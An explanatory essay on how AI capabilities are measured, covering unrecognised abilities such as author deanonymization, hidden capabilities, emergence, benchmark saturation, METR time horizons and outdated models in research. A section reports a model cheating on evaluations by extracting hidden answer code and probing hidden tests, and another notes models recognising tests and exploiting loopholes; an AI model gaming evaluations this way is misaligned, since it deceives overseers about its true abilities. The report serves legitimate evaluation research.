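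Controlled evidence came in November 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews, so the models could not have memorised them. Given a single review and a plain request, the models named the reviewer about half the time. Subject matter may have helped, since a review often reveals its writer's speciality, but the result shows that the ability extends well beyond a few prolific bloggers.

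It is less clear that the ability to identify anonymous users is new in kind. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of them correctly and named the wrong person for 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is in cost. A test list limited to abilities beyond those of human experts would omit this one, even though identifying thousands of people cheaply has consequences that a single expensive investigation doesn't.

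Anthropic may have seen signs of the ability before Piper did. According to a comment on the forum version of *Claude knows who you are*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version, described it detecting a native Russian speaker from six bland words of English. This report is second-hand, and inferring someone's first language, though related, is much easier than naming them. If the report is accurate, Anthropic had a clue months earlier, but it is unclear whether anyone there took it as a reason to test for more.

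### Chess, photographs and hacking

In September 2023 the programmer Grant Slatton reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model built to continue text, played chess at a rating of about 1,800, the level of a strong club player. He had previously concluded from testing the chat versions that GPT models could not play chess. BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, already included a test of finding checkmate in one move, so researchers were testing for chess ability even though it seems surprising in a text predictor. The earlier tests had underestimated that ability.

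Working out where someone took a photograph has a similar history. Gwern's bibliography includes a report from late April 2025 that OpenAI's o3, which had been public for less than two weeks, had beaten a master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street scenes. But the bibliography also lists an academic evaluation of the same ability by Jay and colleagues from that February, so researchers were already studying the task when users discovered how good o3 was at it.

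The most consequential example is Claude Mythos Preview, which SFist reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its ability to break into computers. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That is plausible, since a model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw is well placed to exploit one. But outsiders cannot check the account properly without knowing what was in the training data.

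Even if nobody set out to train Mythos Preview to hack, Anthropic had been testing its models' cybersecurity skills for years, and it noticed this ability in time to change its release plans. The strength of the ability may have surprised Anthropic, but the company already recognised this kind of ability, had tests for it and had people responsible for measuring it. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that training can produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but weak evidence that developers fail to notice them.

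### An ability that ordinary prompts did not reach

People found all of these abilities with fairly ordinary prompts. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied the more troubling possibility that a model has an ability but doesn't show it when asked in the usual way.

They trained a small diffusion model. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn random noise into a picture that matches a description. Each picture was 32 pixels square and contained one circle, red or blue, large or small. The training set had 2,048 pictures of each of three combinations: large red, large blue and small red. It had no small blue circles, so to draw one the model had to learn to vary colour and size separately.

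Park and colleagues saved copies of the model at many points in training and tried to get a small blue circle from each copy in three ways:

- **An ordinary prompt** described a small blue circle in the same form as the training descriptions.
- **Overprompting** exaggerated the colour, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).
- **An internal intervention** left the prompt alone and changed the network's internal activity, adding or subtracting the components that corresponded to concepts such as "blue".

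At first no method worked, and the model drew something closer to a combination it had already seen. From about 6,000 training steps, overprompting and the internal intervention consistently produced small blue circles. Ordinary prompts began to work only at around 8,000 steps, and still failed in some of the five runs. So for at least 2,000 steps, anyone using ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

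Two results suggest that the intervention drew on an ability the model already had, rather than supplying it as a dictionary in the prompt supplies a translation. The same interventions failed before about 6,000 steps, so they could not produce the circle without something in the model to work on. Park and colleagues also put the finished model's component for processing the description into earlier copies. Those copies began to respond to ordinary prompts at about the point in training when the interventions had begun to work. The model had apparently learned to draw the circle before it learned to connect the description to that ability. Neither its training error nor its accuracy on ordinary prompts showed when it had learned to draw one.

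In a more realistic experiment, Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities' faces but left out women wearing hats. After two million training steps, ordinary prompts still did not produce a woman in a hat. Intervening on the model's internals did, with accuracy rising at about 500,000 steps. A developer who tested the finished model only with prompts would have released it without detecting the ability.

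These models are very different from large language models. Colour and size are simple, independent properties, whereas real concepts often depend on one another. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and that most of their evidence comes from artificial data. A more important limit for unknown unknowns is that the researchers knew exactly which combination was missing from the training data and which internal component represented "blue", so they knew what to look for and how to bring it out. The experiment shows that a model can have an ability that prompts don't reveal, but it offers no way to find an ability that nobody has described.

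### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, developers will have less time to think of testing for them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short sums across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at around 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Anyone extending the trend from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

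Researchers could also misread a failure. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but much more training, later did better than chance. Anyone who had accepted the original explanation would have looked for the ability in the wrong kind of model.

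In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. As McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, quotes them, nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make an ability seem to appear suddenly, while continuous ones show smooth and predictable improvement. A task with ten steps shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that it passes only if all ten steps are right. Its chance of passing is then *p*<sup>10</sup>:

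| Accuracy on each step | Chance of passing the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model that improved from 50 to 60 per cent per step would still have about a 55 per cent chance of failing every one of 100 such tasks. A later improvement from 80 to 99 per cent would take it from passing one task in nine to passing nine in ten. A tester who scored only complete tasks would report a sudden new ability, even though scoring each step would have shown the earlier improvement. On real tasks, a model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than this formula predicts.

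Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. On six tasks where accuracy seemed to jump, they also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, and found gradual improvement even in small models that scored close to chance. But they doubted that scoring explained everything, since jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. However, multiple-choice scoring can also hide gradual improvement. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 20 to 30 per cent while a wrong option stays at 35, it still picks the wrong one and scores the same. Their stronger point is that they could not use the gradual measure to predict where accuracy would jump.

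The dispute has not been settled. In a review updated in July 2026, the physicist McKenzie says that researchers are still struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities. Berti and colleagues, whose 2025 survey he cites, link new abilities to the training process as well as to model size, and think that early scaling trends often failed to anticipate leaps in performance. McKenzie doesn't find this surprising, because physicists have mostly found new states of matter by luck, even though they understand materials far better than anyone understands a language model.

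The cause of a jump matters to developers mainly because it determines how much warning they can get. If the underlying skill improves smoothly, scoring the individual steps of a task can give months of notice. The jump in completed tasks is still real for anyone affected by it, since a small improvement can take a model from carrying out nine-tenths of a break-in to completing it. But developers can score the steps only after someone has thought of the task. All the jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted were on existing tests, so the surprise was when a known ability arrived. Wei and colleagues also noted that training did not explicitly include these tasks, and that people probably don't know the full range of tasks that models can do when given a few examples.

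### What the known cases leave out

The known cases give modest support to the weak conclusion that models can have important abilities their developers haven't recognised. In every case, somebody had already thought of the general kind of ability. Author identification comes closest to an unknown unknown, because no major developer is known to have been testing for it when users found it, though a company might have known and kept quiet. None of the cases involves a general system that went unrecognised.

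People can also easily exaggerate, in hindsight, how well an ability was anticipated, because once users have found it, somebody can usually point to an older test that resembles it. "Identifying authors by style" was on scholars' lists for decades, but "an assistant naming the person it is talking to from a paragraph" probably wasn't. The more broadly abilities are labelled, the fewer count as unknown unknowns. A fair check is whether the earlier label would have led a tester to run a test that revealed the ability. The labels for chess and photographs would have, and the one for identifying authors might have if a tester had thought to apply it to chatbots.

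Nobody can tell from the known cases how many abilities remain undiscovered, because those cases include only abilities that people have found. They also overrepresent abilities that people find quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 12 unlisted abilities at release, and that each year users find half of those that remain. After seven months they will have found about four. All four took less than seven months to find, so anyone judging by them would conclude that discovery is fast, even though eight abilities remain unknown. This bias is strongest for the newest models, which are usually the most capable and which people have had the least time to explore.

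The known cases are also skewed towards abilities that are easy to check. Piper knew at once that the model had named the right person, a chess program can confirm that a move is legal, and a map shows where a photograph was taken. If an ability produced what looked like ordinary good advice, or if only a few specialists could confirm that it worked, users might see it many times without recognising it, and it would never appear on a list of surprises.

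## Are tests becoming too easy for the strongest systems?

Testers may look for the right ability, use a good setup, and still underestimate a system because their hardest tasks are too easy for it. If two pupils get full marks on an arithmetic paper, their teacher can't tell from the marks that one of them could also pass a university exam. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The scores then show only the minimum those systems can do.

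When a system saturates a test, its ability is unlikely to be missed altogether, because everyone can see that it did well, but the score doesn't show how strong the ability is. This matters little for advertising a model, but a great deal when a developer has to show that the model falls short of some dangerous level. A model that can do no more than solve every task on a hacking test would get the same score as one that could also break into a bank.

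### How METR fits a time horizon

In 2026, the evaluation organisation METR ran into this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon is based on how long skilled people need for a task, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

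P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent.

In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If *b* is 1, those three horizons lead to these chances of success:

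| Human time for the task | Horizon of 8.5 hours | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 50% | 77% |
| 64 hours | 12% | 20% | 46% |

One-hour tasks barely distinguish the three possible horizons. Sixteen-hour tasks distinguish them well, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Of five such tasks, a model would solve 1.7 on average with the shortest horizon, 2.5 with the middle one and 3.9 with the longest, so one lucky result can move the estimate by many hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14½ hours to eight or 20.

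Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Now suppose a model solves all five of the 16-hour tasks. With *b* still at 1, a horizon shorter than about 19.5 hours would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time, which gives testers a lower limit. They cannot set an upper limit without some failures, because a longer horizon always makes five successes more likely. A horizon of 1,000 hours, for example, fits the result better than one of 100.

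METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and the interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside it. The two intervals can't show how much better the newer model is. A task-by-task comparison would reveal more, since both models were tested on the same suite.

Testers can delay the problem by requiring a higher success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, gives Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours at an 80 per cent success rate, and METR has many more tasks of that length than longer ones. But testers can't keep raising the required rate for long. METR explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

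### When a model cheats

A high score is also uninformative if the model cheated to get it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR got three incompatible time horizons for Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating.

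Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if testers count the cheats as failures, 70 per cent if they count them as successes and 50 per cent if they leave them out. The model's time horizon would then be shorter than, longer than or equal to the length of those tasks, respectively.

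### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR has since moved to harder tests. In September, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another involved rating conceptual arguments.

A larger revision followed on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress is fast and increasingly difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new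 AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Testers can still find tasks that the best models do badly. But a task that every model fails is as useless for ranking them as one that every model passes. METR needs tasks of intermediate difficulty, and it has to keep finding new ones as models improve.

### How long does a benchmark last?

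MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stopped distinguishing the leading models after about four years. Lee records that GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent when the exam came out in 2020, and that leading models have scored between 88 and 93 per cent since 2024. Errors in the questions make it nearly impossible to do better honestly. One of MMLU's creators helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 44.7 per cent by April 2026.

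FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, was saturated within 14 months. The best model scored about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set that September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent, in its more generous harness, in six months.

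Public hacking tests have also quickly become too easy. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents built by Armadin, a security firm, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 its co-founder David Slater considered those tests "useless". He has a commercial interest in promoting his agents, but Stanford's AI Index also found that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Many of the older tests were narrow puzzles, such as a scripted challenge or a search for known bugs. The UK AI Security Institute, which builds its own cyber tasks, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend. Testers can measure this kind of acceleration only while their tests include tasks that the newest models fail.

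These examples are well known partly because the tests fell so fast. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took a more systematic approach and examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They define saturation as the loss of reliable power to distinguish the top models, and measure it by comparing the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

saturation index = exp(−*R*<sup>2</sup>), where *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / (standard error of the difference)

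The index is 1 when the five models tie, and it approaches 0 when the gap between them is much larger than the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. For example, the best model might score 92 per cent on a 400-question test and the fifth best 88 per cent. The test has an index of 0.84, which is highly saturated, if it is counted as 20 questions, but an index of 0.03, which means it separates the models well, if all 400 are counted. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same one of five categories.

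A benchmark can also get a high index when the top models are all equally bad at it, because the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling. "Nearly half are saturated" therefore doesn't mean that nearly half are too easy.

The benchmarks that kept separating models tended to have more questions, and expert-compiled benchmarks did better than others of a similar age. Size helps partly because the formula estimates less noise when there are more questions. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. ARC-AGI, one of the expert-made tests that Akhtar and colleagues cite as unsaturated, has since lost most of its room for improvement. ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on the first version in July 2026.

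Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Many tests therefore stop separating the top models within two years. The study measured each benchmark only once, so it can't show whether new tests become saturated sooner than new tests did five years ago.

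### Why short lifetimes don't prove a growing gap

Even if benchmarks are wearing out sooner, the cause need not be faster progress. In the equation behind Epoch's capability index, a benchmark's score depends on the model's capability and on a slope, α. If the best capability rises by *g* each year, the score climbs from 5 to 95 per cent in

5.9 / (α × *g*) years

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, capability rose by about 0.43 a year in Ho and colleagues' units. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope of 4 would last about 3.4 years. Doubling the speed of progress would halve that time, but so would a slope of 8, which could result from choosing problems of very similar difficulty. A benchmark made up only of extremely hard problems can look impossible for a year and then be solved almost at once.

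The gap between capabilities and tests also depends on how fast people replace old tests, and new ones appear constantly. Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's chosen benchmarks for the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra included Agents' Last Exam and version 0.1 of a science test.

An index that combines many benchmarks can keep rising after some of them become saturated. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to study progress inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index could not have shown that acceleration if all its benchmarks had been saturated.

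The index can also serve as a rough substitute for time horizons that METR can't measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for METR's data. The agreement is encouraging, but the rule comes from models within METR's range, and nobody has checked it beyond that range. The index will also reach a ceiling unless it adds new benchmarks that the best models still fail.

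Mowshowitz describes leading models as tied at 62 on another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis, if Claude Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum setting. The tie could be an early sign of saturation, or the models might be equally good.

Some tests have no fixed maximum. A contestant in the NanoGPT Speedrun can always try to beat the record, and a model that solves an open problem in mathematics can try another. Success on these tests is excellent evidence that a model can do something difficult, but the tests are less useful for measuring how capable it is. Nobody knows how long an unsolved problem would take a person, and a model that fails may have come close or made little progress.

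Real work has no ceiling, because people keep bringing new tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI is assessing its own products, and its researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, the agents did not complete most of these tasks without help, which leaves room to measure further progress.

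Naam goes further and argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do. He calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and nine minutes for Google's. Part of the explanation, given on METR's page, is that its tasks are self-contained and much cleaner than ordinary jobs. A model can therefore become too good for a suite of tidy tasks to measure and still be poor at untidy ones. In that case the developer needs a test of untidy work more urgently than a longer test.

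### What harder tests cost

METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Timing three people on each of twenty such tasks would cost at least $480,000 and take 9,600 hours of skilled work. An AI company could easily pay that but would have more trouble finding the people, because a 160-hour task takes four working weeks and, as Lee points out, many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

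Timing people on long tasks is also slow. If horizons double every four months, the best model's horizon will double while someone completes a four-month task. METR can estimate human times instead, but this makes the results less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) lists guessed times for long tasks as one reason recent horizon estimates are noisy.

Test builders also have to predict how good models will be when a test is ready, and well-informed people get this wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too cautious.

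Grading may become the tightest limit on testing. A computer can check whether a program runs, but METR needed its own researchers to judge whether an AI-designed evaluation was any good. The harder the work, the fewer people can judge it, and many of them are busy. Lee adds that people often disagree about whether a long, open-ended piece of work was done well, even when a person did it. Money can't fully solve this, and if a model surpassed every available grader, testers couldn't reliably grade its best work.

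### Trends and snapshots

METR's horizons below the ceiling form a trend, because METR measured many models in the same way over several years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed them and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The individual horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally changes the horizons but not their doubling time.

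METR's trend would understate recent progress if stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, because their quick times would make those tasks look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length above that. On Lee's figures, the best horizon rose tenfold between GPT-4 and o1, from four to 40 minutes, and 18-fold between o1 and Opus 4.6, from 40 minutes to 12 hours. By Fithian's measure, the second gain in ability was larger relative to the first than those multiples suggest.

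These series show how fast capabilities are growing, but not whether tests are falling further behind. Akhtar and colleagues' count and Slater's verdict on cyber tests can't show that either, because each describes a single moment. To find out, researchers would need to follow every benchmark published in a given year, including those that stay useful, and record when each stopped distinguishing between the best models and when a usable replacement appeared. Repeating this for benchmarks from several different years would show whether the periods without an adequate test are getting longer.

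METR's history is the closest thing to such a record. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May and published results from longer tasks on 20 November. In those six and a half months, a horizon that doubled every four months would have roughly tripled. The gap between METR's tests and the strongest systems therefore widened for half a year and then narrowed, by an amount that depends on how well the new tasks work. This one cycle shows that tests can fall behind for months, but it can't establish that each lag is longer than the last.

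## Are tests missing important capabilities, or overstating them?

Tests that are too easy are part of a wider shortfall. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes how the tests needed to make rigorous claims about a system's safety could outpace the tests that exist, in both number and quality. Important decisions already depended on test results. AI companies had promised stronger protections once a model reached certain abilities, and the European Union's AI Act put extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", which regulators had yet to specify.

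Apollo expects the gap to widen unless people put more effort into testing, for three reasons:

- **More to cover.** GPT-4 has many more uses than GPT-2 had, so testers have more abilities to check.
- **More work per test.** A quiz was enough for most early language models. A model that acts on a computer needs a realistic environment to act in, and one good suite can take a small research team several months.
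- **More at stake.** When a result could delay a product by months, the company has a reason to dispute it, so the test has to withstand closer scrutiny.

The argument about coverage is weaker if abilities tend to rise together, as Epoch's index suggests. The argument about scrutiny concerns the standard of evidence, and changes in that standard could widen the gap even if models stopped improving.

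Apollo based its view that existing tests cover too little on conversations with developers, government institutes and academics, not on measurements. A footnote says that it did no structured interviews. Apollo builds evaluations and was calling for more funding for them. Its staff were well placed to notice a shortage of tests, but their impressions can't show how large it was or how fast it was growing. They thought enough money, people and time could close the gap.

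The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, uses the similar phrase "evaluation gap" for a different problem. It means that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report says tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. But it warns that models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

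People repeat these phrases so often that the evidence can look broader than it is. OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists, then cites the International AI Safety Report to explain it. The citation indicates agreement but doesn't add a second measurement. To find out whether tests are falling behind, researchers have to ask narrower questions, such as which abilities the tests cover, how old the tested models are, and whether scores match what models do in practice.

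### Which abilities do the questions cover?

*Bench-2-CoP*, the 2025 study that found no benchmark questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, measured coverage in detail. The researchers chose six benchmarks, with 194,955 questions, after looking at which ones five large AI companies used. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, label the questions using the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies listed in the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act.

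To check Gemini's labels, the researchers labelled 597 of the questions themselves. Agreement on capabilities was good overall, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers could hardly check whether Gemini recognises questions about the rarest capabilities. It linked only 17 questions to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a random sample of 597 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

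Some of the larger counts are misleading too. Gemini labelled 9,502 questions as testing the processing of several kinds of media, about four-fifths of all its capability labels, but *Bench-2-CoP* acknowledges that most of them only describe a picture or diagram in words. The study also links 844 questions to the risk of losing control of AI. Of these, 813 concern misalignment with human values, but they mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them all correctly and still try to escape supervision.

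The choice of benchmarks made the gaps look larger. The researchers left out coding benchmarks as less relevant to safety, although Apollo notes that people often use one of them, SWE-bench, as a stand-in for the ability to do AI research. They also left out the SecureBio biosecurity tests, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them.

At least two of the three missing capabilities had tests elsewhere. In an early 2025 call for proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy pointed to RE-Bench, which METR used to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research, and to evaluations of scheming, which is relevant to evading oversight. METR added longer AI research tasks in its November 2026 revision. But a dedicated test may still not measure the level of ability that matters. Open Philanthropy's example is Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that measures skills leading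 towards catastrophic cyber-attacks, but not the ability to discover the most valuable unknown flaws in software.

The companies' own tests have a different limit. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, explains that safety frameworks specify dangerous capabilities in advance and that assessments look for those. A developer may do this in several ways:

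- It can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe.
- It can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think an attacker would lack without help, such as laboratory technique.
- It can simulate much of an attack, asking novices to work through the steps with and without the model.

A simulation could reveal useful help that nobody had listed as a separate skill, which makes it the best of these methods for finding surprises. But somebody has to choose which attack to simulate, and the simulation would not reveal abilities irrelevant to that attack.

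*Bench-2-CoP* counted questions at only one point in time, so it can't show whether coverage is getting better or worse. A repeat count would also need to include companies' private tests, which may cover abilities that public benchmarks omit.

### Testing older models

Even a well-chosen test gives outdated results if researchers run it on an old model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best ones available. They searched a database for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks, such as medical, legal or educational ones. For each paper, they compared the score of its most capable model on Epoch's index with that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

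The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication.

The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Fewer than one in five of the papers whose full text they could analyse gave the date of the tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, and then tried other delays:

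| Treatment of missing test dates | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 |

The top row is closest to what a reader faces on publication day. The bottom row involves no guessing but covers only 746 papers, whose authors may also have chosen their models more carefully. The gap was positive and growing under every assumed delay, so its direction is more certain than its size.

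A gap in points can grow even when researchers are no slower than before, if models improve faster. Epoch dates such an acceleration to April 2024, so a constant delay of nine months would have meant a gap of about 5.5 points before that month and 10.5 points after it. Gringras and Salahshoor's average monthly gap grew by more than this, from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026, which suggests that the delay also grew. The comparison is rough, partly because it starts in the first month when the average gap was above zero.

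Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the delay in time instead. They mapped 11,628 medical publications and, where they could, calculated how old the newest model named was at publication. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Some increase was to be expected, because a model its company stops updating gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached nearly 33 months. Researchers' move to newer models offset only a little over half of the ageing.

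Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tended to use the oldest models. In the median randomised trial, the model had come out 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper released before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies, but there were only 22 such trials. A model that is current when a long trial begins can also be discontinued by the time the results are published, as would have happened if researchers had chosen GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and published two years later.

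Researchers may also use a current model in a poor setup. In the full texts Gringras and Salahshoor examined, only 21.2 per cent of papers on models capable of reasoning stated whether reasoning was on. They also illustrate how small losses could multiply. If nine features of a setup each preserve 90 per cent of performance, together they preserve 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39 per cent. Real losses overlap, so this figure is not an estimate, but it shows how a paper could greatly understate a model's capabilities without any single serious mistake.

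A company can test a model before anyone outside has access to it, so these delays don't show that developers are slow to test their own models. Doctors, teachers and officials who rely on published research are the most likely to be out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, so a reader may assume that a finding about an old model applies to current ones.

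Testing old models will usually make AI look weaker than it is. But Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any experiments with newer models, so they measured how dated the evidence was, not how many conclusions were wrong. They expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use models that were further behind than those in papers with positive conclusions, but found no clear difference.

### When scores are too high

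A model may do well on a test because it has already seen the questions. *Bench-2-CoP* cites research in which many leading models showed signs of having memorised test data from two mathematics benchmarks. Testers can cause this problem by giving questions to a model whose developer may later train on them. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Balloccu and colleagues, who audited 255 studies and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to models within a year.

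Faulty questions usually make a model look less capable than it is. SWE-bench originally contained 2,294 problems from real software projects, each of which a model had to solve by changing the code. According to Apollo, people later found that a significant number of the problems were too vague or impossible to solve, which made all the published scores misleading. SWE-bench Verified, the second version, kept only problems that software engineers had checked by hand, but this doesn't stop later models from training on them.

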